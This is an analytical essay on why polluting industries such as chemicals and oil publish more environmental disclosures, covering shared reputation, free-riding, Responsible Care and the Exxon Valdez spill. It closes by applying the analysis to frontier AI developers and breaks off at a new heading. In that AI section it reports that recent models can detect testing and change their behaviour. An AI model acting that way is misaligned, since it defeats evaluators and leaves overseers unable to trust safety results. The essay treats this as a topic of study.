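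Polls suggest that American chemical companies shared a reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's own polls found that most people didn't distinguish between individual companies and the industry as a whole. People who lived within a few miles of a plant did, as Tirole's reasoning would predict, because they knew more about a particular company.

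A company's mistake can even damage the reputation of a different industry. *Voluntary Codes*, a book edited by Kernaghan Webb, quotes the president of the Canadian chemical producers' association complaining that a mistake by a paint or plating company would produce headlines about chemicals and hurt his members.

One firm's bad work can hurt another's reputation even when customers can tell the two apart. *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) models two groups of producers that customers can easily distinguish. Bad work by one group doesn't affect the other's reputation if their costs of doing good work are unrelated, but it does if those costs are the same, because customers then learn something about both groups. So people who know that Shell isn't Exxon may still think less of Shell after an Exxon spill if they believe that the two companies ship oil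 in much the same way.

### Why each firm would rather leave it to the others

Suppose disclosing costs a firm 3 and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 10, shared equally among the industry's n firms. A firm that discloses alone gains 10/n − 3.

| Firms in the industry | Discloser's share of the benefit | Cost | Net gain from disclosing alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3 | +2.0 |
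| 3 | 3.3 | 3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3 | −2.0 |

A firm therefore gains by disclosing alone only if there are three firms or fewer. Yet every firm would be better off if they all disclosed. With ten firms, each would pay 3 and receive 10, for a net gain of 7. But any one of them could then stop disclosing, save 3 and lose only the 1 it received from its own disclosure, leaving it with 9. If they all reason this way, nobody discloses and none of them gains anything.

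The free-rider problem is a serious difficulty for the idea that firms talk to protect their industry. King and Lenox's data cover about 1,500 American firms with chemical plants. A small firm among them that voluntarily publishes a report is probably doing so for its own benefit, since its share of any benefit to the industry would be tiny.

If disclosure costs a firm 3 and brings the industry a benefit of 10, a firm that makes up 40% of the industry and gets 40% of the benefit gains 4. It will therefore disclose whatever other firms do. A few large firms might then protect the whole industry's reputation through their own disclosures, which may be another reason large firms disclose more.

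### What a trade association can change

An association can make disclosure a condition of membership. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 2 by no longer disclosing, so it will stay if the benefits only members get, minus its dues, are worth more than 2. Technical advice might be one such benefit. Lobbying is a weaker reason to stay, because looser regulation helps non-members too. Nash, who has studied these associations, makes the same point about the economic benefits of lobbying.

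An association can also organise a group just large enough for its members to gain. If four of the ten firms agree to disclose, each pays 3 and receives 4. If one leaves, the other three only break even and may stop disclosing, and the firm that left would then lose its gain of 1. So all four have a reason to stay, even though the other six receive 4 each without paying. Lenox describes a similar model by Segerson and Dawson, in which some firms take part because they fear that the effort would otherwise fail and bring on regulation.

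Associations have few ways to punish members that cheat. Antitrust law makes fines risky and prevents firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and a member that objects to a penalty can leave. Competitors may also distrust whoever proposes the scheme. Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* describes how Californian clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops after a scandal in 1995. The efforts failed because competitors suspected that the alliance was another form of competition.

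Yue and Ingram's main case is the New York Clearing House Association, which succeeded in protecting confidence in its member banks during panics. It could inspect, punish and expel banks. The banks also had experience working together, belonged to a close-knit community and could measure what each one contributed and used. Few industries have all of these advantages.

According to Nash, American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. We would expect this pattern if the codes are meant to repair an industry's shared reputation. It would also fit a narrower aim of preventing regulation, which is more likely in those industries.

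The best-known code is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted in October 1989. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* says an association survey had found that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, lists building the industry's credibility among the programme's aims, along with reducing accidents and pollution and involving local communities.

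Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The part most relevant to disclosure, on community awareness, required extensive outreach to local officials. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. A firm that valued its membership therefore had a reason to talk to the public that it might not otherwise have had.

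The rules were much weaker on what firms had to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but didn't say how large, so a company could set its own targets. Each member graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote their paper, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

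### Chemical accidents and other firms' share prices

Barnett and King tested whether firms share a reputation, and whether Responsible Care helped to protect it, by looking at how accidents affected other companies' share prices. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 possible accidents in newspaper and news agency reports, and could establish the date, place, severity and responsible firm for 123. They dropped 15 in which nobody was hurt, 15 that coincided with other important company news, and Bhopal because it was so extreme, which left 92.

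For each accident, they compared every firm's share price over the following five days with the price predicted by its usual relationship to the market. If a share normally rises 1% when the market rises 1%, but this time it doesn't move, its abnormal return is −1%. The firms responsible for the accidents lost about 1.0% on average. Other firms lost more when they had a plant in the same narrow branch of the industry as the accident, and when the accident injured more employees or killed one.

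The spillover was small before Bhopal, grew after it and nearly disappeared once Responsible Care began. The table shows how an accident with an average number of injuries affected other firms in the same branch. The last column is a rough estimate based on the share of the data in each period.

| Period | Change in other firms' share prices | Approximate number of accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
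| 1980–1984, before Bhopal | −0.3% | 4 |
| 1985–1989, after Bhopal | −1.1% | 16 |
| 1990–2000, Responsible Care | negligible | 73 |

A company worth $1 billion loses $11 million in market value if its shares fall 1.1% after an accident at another company's plant. Managers seem to have noticed this risk. A Dow Chemical vice president recalled learning from Bhopal that even a company with the best record in the world would suffer if another had an accident.

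Barnett and King then looked at who benefited from Responsible Care. If investors had taken membership as a sign that a firm was unusually safe, members should have lost less than non-members when another company had an accident. Instead, the estimates suggest that members lost slightly more, although the difference could easily be chance.

Before the programme, an accident at an association member hurt other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards, it hurt them about 0.3 points less. Accidents at non-members became only slightly less harmful to others, and that change wasn't statistically significant. So members seem to have reduced the damage their own accidents did to the whole industry, including firms that never joined. This is the strongest evidence that such a programme can protect a shared reputation.

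Barnett and King think communication is the likely reason. People who have toured a plant and heard about its risks learn less from a later accident, so they have less reason to change their minds about the industry. The programme also helped companies respond quickly after an accident. But Barnett and King didn't measure how much any firm communicated or whether members followed the rules. Better lobbying could have had some of the same effect.

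The timing is also less informative than it looks, because many things besides Responsible Care changed around 1989. For example, the first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory had recently become available. Memories of Bhopal were also fading, although Barnett and King found no significant effect when they added the time since the disaster to their model. The comparison between accidents at members and non-members is more convincing because its result held when they controlled for the year.

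The margins of error in the study's main comparison between periods are also too narrow. They are about what one would get by treating all 30,751 observations as independent, which they are far from being. Each accident supplies over 300 observations, one for each of the other firms, and chemical shares tend to rise and fall together. The comparison between 1985–1989 and the 1990s depends on about 90 accidents, and the pre-Bhopal figure on about four. The increase after Bhopal is therefore quite uncertain, though the later decrease is somewhat more secure.

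### Whether members cut pollution faster

Responsible Care could have protected the chemical industry's reputation by making its plants cleaner. King and Lenox tested whether it did make them cleaner, using Toxics Release Inventory data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by plant size.

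Larger companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members. So were better-known companies, judged by whether business students recognised the name or any of its brands. This fits the free-rider example, because these companies have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to be dirtier than similar firms and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. They may have joined because following a recognised code makes it easier for a company to argue after an accident that it wasn't negligent.

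If so, the programme had private benefits as well as shared ones, and membership alone can't reveal why a firm joined. King and Lenox also warn that a common code can make dirty firms harder to spot. Without one, firms would respond to pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. An association could therefore protect a shared reputation while making firms more dependent on it.

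Members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, and in the simpler analysis they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, and the decline sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it.

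The comparison is difficult because the dirtier firms chose to join, and they might have had more trouble cutting pollution with or without the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They reasoned that pressure on a company's New Jersey plant, for example, might lead the company to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the programme too without directly changing pollution there.

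Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution relative to the size of the plant's workforce. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the programme. The method fails if a company that cleans up one plant can then clean up its others more cheaply, which seems quite possible. But that would more likely make the programme look better than it was, so correcting for it would probably not show that members improved faster.

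Together with Barnett and King's results, this suggests that Responsible Care calmed investors without making members cleaner than other firms. It may still have prevented accidents, which neither pollution study measured. The simplest explanation is that the benefit came from talking to the public and politicians, which a trade association can do whether or not its members pollute less.

These findings apply to the early programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system. King says in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association responded to the research by adding outside checks and a way to discipline members, and that later work suggests these changes helped.

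### Other oil companies after the Exxon Valdez

Patten (1992), *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill*, comes closest to testing whether firms disclose more when a competitor damages the industry's reputation. Share prices and pollution figures can't show this. Patten compared how much American oil companies other than Exxon wrote about the environment in their annual reports before and after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. They wrote significantly more after the spill.

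This is what we would expect from a reputation commons, and oil executives described their position in similar terms. Barnett and King quote one at Amoco who said that his company had been "doing fine" until the public painted it with the same brush as Exxon. In November 1989, the US transportation secretary told the industry's trade association that oil companies had to work harder to get their message across to the public and Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Spill Leaves Mark on Oil Industry*.

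But the increase in disclosure doesn't show why each company wrote more. Larger companies added more, and so did the part-owners of Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan pipeline and was responsible for the first response to the spill. Those part-owners had their own conduct to defend. Other companies may have wanted to show that they were safer than Exxon, which would help their own reputation rather than the industry's, or may have copied their rivals. Some had more to report because the industry had started to fund research on cleaning up spills.

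Here too, the timing makes it hard to say how much of the increase the spill caused. Mobil's president called the 1990s "the decade of the environment", and companies in many industries may have been writing more about the environment by then. The study had no comparison group from outside the oil industry to check this. Patten suggested studying how other industries respond to threats, which led to the work by Campbell and colleagues, but their mixed results leave the question open.

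In an environmental progress report after the accident, Exxon said it had a special obligation to report because the spill had overshadowed its record and made people doubt that it was a good steward of the environment. A company may not state its real motives in such a document, but this one is at least plausible, and Exxon could have had it even if oil companies didn't share a reputation.

### How to separate group motives from individual ones

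The argument is weakest in moving from sharing a reputation to disclosing in order to protect it. When an accident at one firm lowers another's share price, investors evidently think the two have something in common, which gives the second firm a reason to want a better reputation for the industry. But the firm may not act on that reason, and the free-rider problem suggests that it often won't. Barnett and King call themselves agnostic on whether the spillovers they measured drove firms to create Responsible Care, although they think fear of larger accidents played a part.

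Share prices are also an imperfect guide to reputation. They can fall because investors expect tighter rules or more expensive insurance for everyone, even if nobody thinks any worse of the other firms. Conversely, an oil company's shares could hold steady or rise after the Exxon Valdez spill even as its reputation suffered, because petrol prices rose sharply, as Patten and Nance point out in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*.

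The best evidence of motive so far comes from the chemical association's confidential papers. Givel, cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used them to conclude that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. This supports a group motive for the association's own messages, but it is weaker evidence of why a particular member publishes a long report under its own name. Companies can also use environmental policy against each other. The Cato Institute contrasts Responsible Care with the approach of DuPont, which used its environmental stance to encourage new regulations that raised its rivals' costs.

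Researchers could learn more from cases in which the two motives predict different things:

| What to look at | If firms mainly protect the group | If firms mainly protect themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a firm publishes after a rival's accident | Reassurance about the industry | Evidence that it is safer than the rival |
| Whose losses its earlier disclosure reduces | Other firms' losses when it has an accident | Its own losses when a rival has one |
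| Small firms without a trade association | Mostly silent | Disclose when they have something to gain |
| What happens when outsiders can compare firms | Less reason to talk for the industry | More reason for clean firms to publish figures |

Barnett and King's results fit the group column's prediction about whose losses fall, but they measured membership rather than disclosure. *The BP Oil Spill*, a study of the 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, explains the individual version of the test. If voluntary disclosure theory is right, oil companies that disclosed more before the spill should have lost less afterwards, because investors would expect them to adapt to new rules more cheaply. A full test would also measure how much a company's earlier disclosure reduces its competitors' losses when that company has an accident.

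The Toxics Release Inventory could be used to test the last row of the table. Mines and power stations joined it several years after manufacturers, so researchers could compare what these firms published before and after outsiders could see each company's toxic releases. If the firms had been talking mainly to protect a shared reputation, they should have made fewer general statements about their industry after joining, relative to firms in industries whose coverage didn't change, and clean firms should have published more figures of their own. The comparison would be imperfect because the new data would also have brought more criticism of the whole industry, giving firms another reason to defend it together.

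## Other explanations for the industry gap

Oil and chemical companies could publish more about the environment than retailers even if they didn't care about their reputation. They have more pollution to report, the law may require them to report more, and their investors may ask for more. They may also copy one another's reports. All four probably contribute to the gap, though legal duties can't explain all of it and copying doesn't explain how it began. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to reputation.

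### More to report

A refinery that contaminates its site may face a clean-up bill large enough to hurt its profits, while a bank's own operations rarely create such bills. Investors would therefore expect the refinery's owner to write about contamination, but wouldn't notice if the bank left it out. This would explain why high-impact industries led on environmental topics but not on social ones in American reports from 1977. *Glitter or Gold?* (2023), which used language models to extract topics from sustainability reports, also found that the topics companies cover vary with their business. Companies that use a lot of water stressed water, and makers of everyday consumer goods stressed packaging.

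Some industries have far more at stake financially. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng used a list from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, an American non-profit, that identifies which of six environmental issues, such as air quality or hazardous waste, are financially material in each industry. An issue is financially material if a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it. Of the 1,567 American companies that Kim and Cheng matched to the list, over 400 were in industries where none of the six issues was material.

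They left those companies out and studied 929 others from 2003 to 2016, using 176 items a company might disclose. On average, only 22% of a company's environmental disclosures concerned a financially material issue. Another 28% were general, such as having an environmental management system, and 14% covered minor issues that aren't on the list. The rest concerned issues that are on the list but not material in the company's industry.

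The 22% figure is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks. If 35 of the 176 items were material in some industry, a company there that disclosed every item would find that only 20% of its disclosures were material. Still, companies evidently publish a lot that has little to do with their finances.

Kim and Cheng also found that companies with worse environmental scores devoted a smaller share of their disclosures to material issues. This fits poorly with the idea that firms disclose what matters financially, because poor performers probably have larger liabilities to report. But a score one standard deviation worse went with a share only half a percentage point smaller.

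If environmental information matters more to investors in high-impact industries, share prices there should react more when companies publish it. Zhou and colleagues found something like this in China after the government announced its carbon targets in 2020. In high-carbon industries, companies that published carbon figures had higher returns and less volatile share prices, while there was no significant change in low-carbon industries.

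However, most of the high-carbon results were significant only at the 10% level, and the low-carbon estimates were very imprecise. The estimated gain in one outcome, a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets, was about three times as large in low-carbon industries. So the study doesn't establish that investors care more about carbon figures from high-carbon industries.

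If high-impact firms disclose more only because they have more to report, they should disclose more than other firms about financially material issues, but not about general commitments or minor issues. Firms that want to protect their reputation have reason to disclose those too.

### Legal duties

Environmental law requires a chemical company to measure its emissions, so it already has figures to report. Stock market rules can also require more disclosure from polluters, because they have more lawsuits and clean-up costs to declare.

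Welbeck, Owusu and colleagues (2017), in *Determinants of environmental disclosures of listed firms in Ghana*, give legal duties as a main reason for the gap they found. They searched the annual reports of 17 companies from 2003 to 2012 and counted matches for 13 terms based on the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines. They classed 12 companies as environmentally sensitive, including a brewer and an oil company but no mining companies. The other five were banks and insurers. The sensitive companies disclosed more than the banks and insurers, after controlling for size, age, profitability and other characteristics. They point out that Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency requires manufacturing and mining firms to report to it periodically, and publishes ratings of them.

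The data barely support a gap, let alone this explanation of it. Before any adjustment, the banks and insurers scored higher than the sensitive companies. The correlation between disclosure and being in a sensitive industry was −0.39, which implies roughly 33 search-term matches per report for sensitive companies and 55 for the others. This is probably because the search terms included "product", "services" and "compliance", which a bank can use often without discussing the environment. The five banks and insurers used "services" 1,377 times, against 954 times for the 12 sensitive companies. The banks and insurers never mentioned emissions, but the sensitive companies mentioned them only eight times in ten years.

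The sensitive companies disclosed more only in a regression that adjusted for total assets, which are usually very large at banks. With five firms in the comparison group, the effect of being a bank is hard to separate from the effect of having large assets. The industry difference was also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.117) when Welbeck and colleagues accounted for the similarity of each company's reports from year to year.

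They didn't test the legal explanation either, for example by comparing required items with voluntary ones. They describe environmental disclosure in Ghana as voluntary and say enforcement seems to be lacking. Reporting to a regulator also differs from writing to shareholders. And because the agency publishes its ratings, a company might write more in its annual report to defend its reputation. In that case, the rule would lead companies to protect their reputations rather than be an alternative explanation for the disclosure.

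France offers better evidence that the law can increase disclosure. In 2001 it began to require listed companies to publish environmental information. *France's new economic regulations* followed 26 of the country's largest listed companies until 2011 and found a significant and lasting improvement in their reporting. Reporting was growing in many countries at the time, so some of this might have happened anyway. The French law also covered listed companies in general, not just polluters, and such a rule could even narrow the gap by forcing industries that disclose less to catch up.

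Under the European Union's newer standards, it is hard to separate the effect of legal duties from that of having more to report. The same rules cover companies in every sector, but a company can generally leave out the details of topics it judges immaterial. EFRAG (2025), the body that drafts the standards, found that only 10% of companies in the first year considered all ten topics material. In the second year, companies named 6.4 topics on average, according to XBRL International's *What 905 ESRS statements reveal about ESG reporting in Europe*. If an oil company covers nine topics and a software company covers four, the law requires both reports, but the difference comes from what the companies do.

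If legal duties cause the gap, it should disappear for information that no law requires. *Chitchat with AI* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. The study used a language model to score the quality of companies' answers to CDP's voluntary climate questionnaire from 2010 to 2020. Technology, media and communications companies consistently ranked higher than those in manufacturing, transport and heavy industry. But the scores measure quality rather than quantity, and they cover only companies that answered. The sectors are also too broad to show how oil or mining companies scored.

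Other voluntary disclosures, however, suggest that legal duties are not the only cause of the gap, though they may enlarge it. Mining and energy companies disclosed the most about the environment on New Zealand company websites, where firms could largely choose what to publish. American firms with poor environmental records chose to disclose environmental spending that was usually too small to be financially material.

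### Investors and home governments

*Asymmetric Response* (Toms, 2008; journal version by Massoud, Toms and Hasseldine, 2009) examines whom multinational companies disclose for. If managers felt equally responsible to everyone their operations affect, a company should publish more as it expands into more countries. If managers instead respond to pressure, it should publish more when shareholders and the public at home have more power over them.

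The study covered 87 oil and gas companies, 22 chemical companies and 16 transport companies. Toms counted the sentences on social and environmental matters in their annual reports for 2000. The average company operated in 18 countries and had two foreign stock market listings. The number of countries made no clear difference to disclosure, but each additional foreign listing was associated with about 25% more disclosure.

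Companies also disclosed more when they operated in politically risky countries, and less when their home country scored poorly on an index of environmental conditions and regulation. The home country's score mattered more than the scores of the countries where a company operated. Toms concludes that managers put shareholders first, the public at home second and people affected by their foreign operations last.

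The finding about foreign listings is useful, but the measures are indirect. Toms did not record what investors asked for, and companies that are already open may be more willing to list abroad. The environmental index includes air and water quality, so it is only a rough measure of the public's lobbying power. The results for political risk abroad and for home-country conditions were no longer statistically significant in the version that measured sentences per page. Companies with more volatile shares disclosed less, which is hard to square with the investor explanation because investors in risky companies might be expected to want more information.

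Toms's study can't directly explain the industry gap, because all three industries in its sample pollute heavily. Foreign listings could explain the gap only if oil companies had more of them than retailers, or had more demanding investors. Listings also don't account for every difference between industries, since chemical companies in the sample disclosed more than oil and transport companies even with listings held constant.

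The Chinese data suggest the same thing. In Zhou and colleagues' model, companies listed overseas had about 3.2 times the odds of publishing carbon figures, and state-owned companies about 1.2 times. Being in a high-carbon industry still predicted disclosure after controlling for both factors, though that estimate is hard to interpret.

Lenders could also push companies to disclose, since a bank may lose its money if clean-up costs ruin a borrower. If they did, companies with more debt should disclose more. But in the Chinese data, companies whose ratio of liabilities to assets was ten percentage points higher had about 10% lower odds of publishing carbon figures. This isn't a direct test, because liabilities include much more than bank loans.

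If investor demand explains the gap, it should be widest among companies with many outside shareholders and small among private ones. A family-owned chemical company has no outside shareholders to reassure, but public distrust of chemicals may still hurt it. If such companies publish as much as listed competitors of the same size, that would suggest that companies disclose more to protect their reputations than to satisfy investors.

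### Copying rivals

A company that isn't sure what to put in an environmental report can copy what its competitors report. Copying takes little work and makes the company less likely to stand out.

Aerts, Cormier and Magnan, in *Intra-industry imitation in corporate environmental disclosure*, looked for imitation among companies in Canada, Germany and France over six years. (A journal published it in 2006 as *Intra-industry imitation in corporate environmental reporting*.) They measured how similar each company's disclosures were to those of other companies in the same industry and country. Where reports were more alike in one period, they tended to become even more alike in the next. This tendency was stronger for numbers and sums of money than for descriptions, and stronger in Canada, where environmental reporting had developed earlier.

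Copying among companies in an industry can only enlarge an existing gap. Suppose four oil companies publish 40, 10, 10 and 10 pages, and four retailers publish 10 each. The oil companies average 17.5 pages, so the gap is 7.5. If the other three oil companies copy the leader, the gap grows to 30. But the leader must have had some other reason to publish 40 pages, such as a spill or a demand from investors. Copying could therefore turn a fairly small difference in public pressure into a large difference in disclosure over time.

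Copying is also hard to distinguish from companies responding to the same events. If a new accounting rule made every mining company report its clean-up liabilities, their reports would grow more alike even if no company read another's. Such a rule might explain why the pattern was stronger for sums of money. Aerts and colleagues report that the pattern held after they accounted for economic factors, but a shared rule or consultant could still explain some of it.

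Press coverage weakened the tendency to copy. Companies in the news may have to answer specific accusations, and copying a competitor's report won't help much with those. In Reverte's Spanish sample, high-impact firms got more press coverage, so copying may be weakest in the industries that disclose the most. Cormier and Gomez-Gutierrez (2018), in *On the search for mimetic patterns in environmental disclosure*, studied the same three countries again and found that copying varied with the topic, the country and how environmentally sensitive the industry was.

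Companies may also copy firms outside their industry, which would shrink the gap. Hassani and colleagues found similar styles of climate reporting across American sectors and interpreted this as imitation. They had only one report per company, though, so they couldn't see who copied whom.

Climate commitments were emphasised in 96% of reports from materials companies, 77% from finance and 75% from energy. None of the explanations predicts that materials and energy, both heavily polluting sectors, would be at opposite ends. The scoring may be the cause, because a report counted only if commitments appeared in more than 40% of its climate paragraphs. An energy company's report with commitments in 35 of 100 climate paragraphs would not count, while a bank's report with commitments in five of ten would.

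If copying between competitors helps explain the gap between industries, a company should expand its report after a leading competitor does, and on the same topics. The gap should also persist after the pressure that started it fades. By contrast, if firms disclose to protect their reputation, they should cut back once the public trusts them again.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

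| Explanation | Does the gap persist for information no law requires? | Does disclosure rise after a rival's accident? | Where should the gap be widest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting a shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Industries whose firms outsiders can't tell apart |
| More to report | Yes, on financially material issues | Only if the firm's own expected costs rise | Financially material issues |
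| Legal duties | No | Only if the rules change | Required items |
| Investors and home governments | Yes | Yes, if they see the same risk in the firm | Firms with many outside shareholders |
| Copying rivals | Yes, once a leader has started | Only if a leading firm writes more first | Topics that leading firms already cover |

Existing studies can rule out only simple versions of these explanations. They limit how much legal duties and copying can explain, and Toms's results make it unlikely that multinationals disclose in proportion to the number of countries they affect. Firms in these industries may still disclose more because they have more to report or because investors demand it, and no study has shown that reputation matters after accounting for both.

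A rival's accident is not a decisive test. Other oil companies wrote more about the environment after the Exxon Valdez spill, but they may have been answering investors' questions about their own tankers or reporting higher expected costs.

Minor issues would make a better test, because investors have little reason to ask about them and few laws cover them. If oil companies still disclose more about them than banks do, that would point to reputation or copying as an explanation. Kim and Cheng's 176 items already separate minor issues from material ones, so researchers could start by adding back the roughly 400 companies the study left out.

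## Whether frontier AI now looks like a high-impact industry

Frontier AI developers have an industry body, a joint accord with the White House and lengthy published policies on how their products could contribute to a disaster. In these respects they resemble the chemical companies of the early 1990s. But the explanations for why polluting industries disclose so much depend on more specific conditions, and frontier AI meets some of them much more fully than others.

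| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders can't trace feared harms to particular firms | Partly met. They can sometimes tell who caused an incident, but not who is careful. |
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Plausible. One incident had political effects on the whole industry. |
| The firms have a joint body | Met, though the body has little power. |
| Firms volunteer more than comparable sectors | Unclear. They publish a lot, and the law now requires some of it. |
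| Disclosure doesn't track conduct | Unclear. There are telling cases, but outsiders can't see enough conduct to compare firms. |

### Whether outsiders can tell developers apart

A shared reputation depends mostly on outsiders not knowing, before an accident, which companies are careful. It depends less on whether they know afterwards which company caused the accident. When a tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the public knew whose tanker it was and still thought worse of other oil companies.

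AI developers disclose little that would let outsiders judge how careful each one is. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this secrecy makes it hard to check safety claims or to decide who is liable when harm occurs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test or whether the company withheld bad results. Several of that paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they may gain from the audits they recommend. But the point about withheld results is hard to dispute, since a company that runs its own tests can usually choose which results to publish.

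The problem is smaller for everyday faults. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that consumers can look up how often chatbots make things up and read reviews of the code they write. Businesses find it harder to predict what will happen when they use an AI system widely. So each developer could have its own reputation for reliability while sharing one with the others for rare disasters.

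Full disclosure might not solve this. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect testing and adjust their behaviour. A chimney can't do this, although its owner might cut emissions during an inspection. A developer could therefore honestly publish good test results for a dangerous model. Rost argues more broadly that disclosure works less well as AI systems outgrow their overseers. The argument rests on one person's ratings of six cases, and Rost accepts that weak institutions could explain the pattern instead.

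Tracing harm after the event looks easier, at least sometimes. In 2026 a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to a class action against OpenAI. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by pointing to the autonomous nature of the incident. It seems clear whose AI was involved. An attack by someone who had consulted three different chatbots, or who ran a downloaded model on a private computer, would be much harder to trace.

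There is also no public register of AI harms like the Toxics Release Inventory. Creating one would be difficult because incident counts are hard to compare. Suppose one company reports 40 incidents in a billion conversations and another reports 10 in 100 million. The first has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, 0.04 per million conversations against 0.1. The first company may also have found more incidents because it looked harder. Toxic releases raise similar problems of scale, but a pound of benzene is the same at every plant.

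Opinion polls could show whether the public judges AI developers separately, as the chemical industry's own polls did for its members. Pollsters would need to ask about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name and compare the answers. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) offers less direct evidence, reporting that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Legitimacy theory treats this sort of public pressure as a threat. But people can want rules without distrusting the companies, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation themselves.

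### What one developer's failure does to the others

Trout argues that a catastrophic accident at one AI developer would damage the reputation of them all, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant did to American nuclear power companies. The public and regulators turned against the whole nuclear industry, which became less profitable and expanded more slowly. Plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" and began to police one another.

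Nuclear plant owners also had a reason to keep quiet. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. According to Trout, it ended in an abrupt settlement because other plant owners wanted to avoid more bad publicity. This complicates the idea that firms in a distrusted industry disclose information to protect it. Firms that share a reputation have reason to publish reassuring material, but also to discourage one another from publishing anything alarming. If AI developers share a reputation, we might expect them to publish many general statements about safety and few detailed accounts of failures.

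Trout identifies two problems that developers would have to solve together. One is free-riding, in which a developer that cuts corners keeps the savings but bears only part of the damage to the industry. The other, the unilateralist's curse, arises even if every developer cares only about the public good. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of n developers makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 26% for six developers and 46% for twelve. Developers that use similar tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower this chance, but it would still rise with the number of developers.

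This whole argument relies on evidence from other industries. Trout wrote in 2025 that there was no direct evidence because no severe AI accident of this kind had yet happened. Trout also works for a company that insures AI products, and the article recommends compulsory insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

The Hugging Face breach is a small test of the argument. Duball says it set off the push for safety measures that led to the White House Accord in September 2026. OpenAI was the company in trouble, but five others also promised new controls and audits, so one company's failure evidently had political consequences for its rivals.

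It is less clear that the rivals were worse off. The promises are voluntary and may have spared the companies stricter requirements. Duball also mentions many other cybersecurity incidents and developers' calls to slow down, so there might have been an accord without the breach. Better evidence of a harmful spillover would be customers leaving Google or Anthropic because of what happened at OpenAI, or regulators imposing costs on those companies.

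Barnett and King's method of studying chemical accidents through share prices would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing dates only from 2026. Suppose, for example, that an incident at OpenAI cuts the value of Google's AI business by 5%, and that this business makes up a tenth of Google's value. Google's shares should then fall by 0.5%. If they typically move about 3% in five days for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need roughly 140 independent observations to distinguish the fall from chance. Six companies and a handful of incidents would supply far fewer, and those observations would not be fully independent because technology shares tend to move together.

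The prospectus itself may be more useful. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of unpredictable legal claims and of harm from its systems' autonomous abilities, which are risks from its own products. If developers also list their rivals' accidents as business risks, that would be fairly good evidence that they believe they share a reputation.

The evidence from insurers is mixed. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from cover. A blanket exclusion would treat careful and careless developers alike, as we would expect if insurers couldn't tell them apart. However, Trout lists established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb, and several start-ups, that sell cover for small and medium-sized AI failures, so some insurers evidently think they can price these risks. A spillover would require insurers to react to a particular company's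 accident, and none of this evidence shows them doing so.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the example of nuclear power

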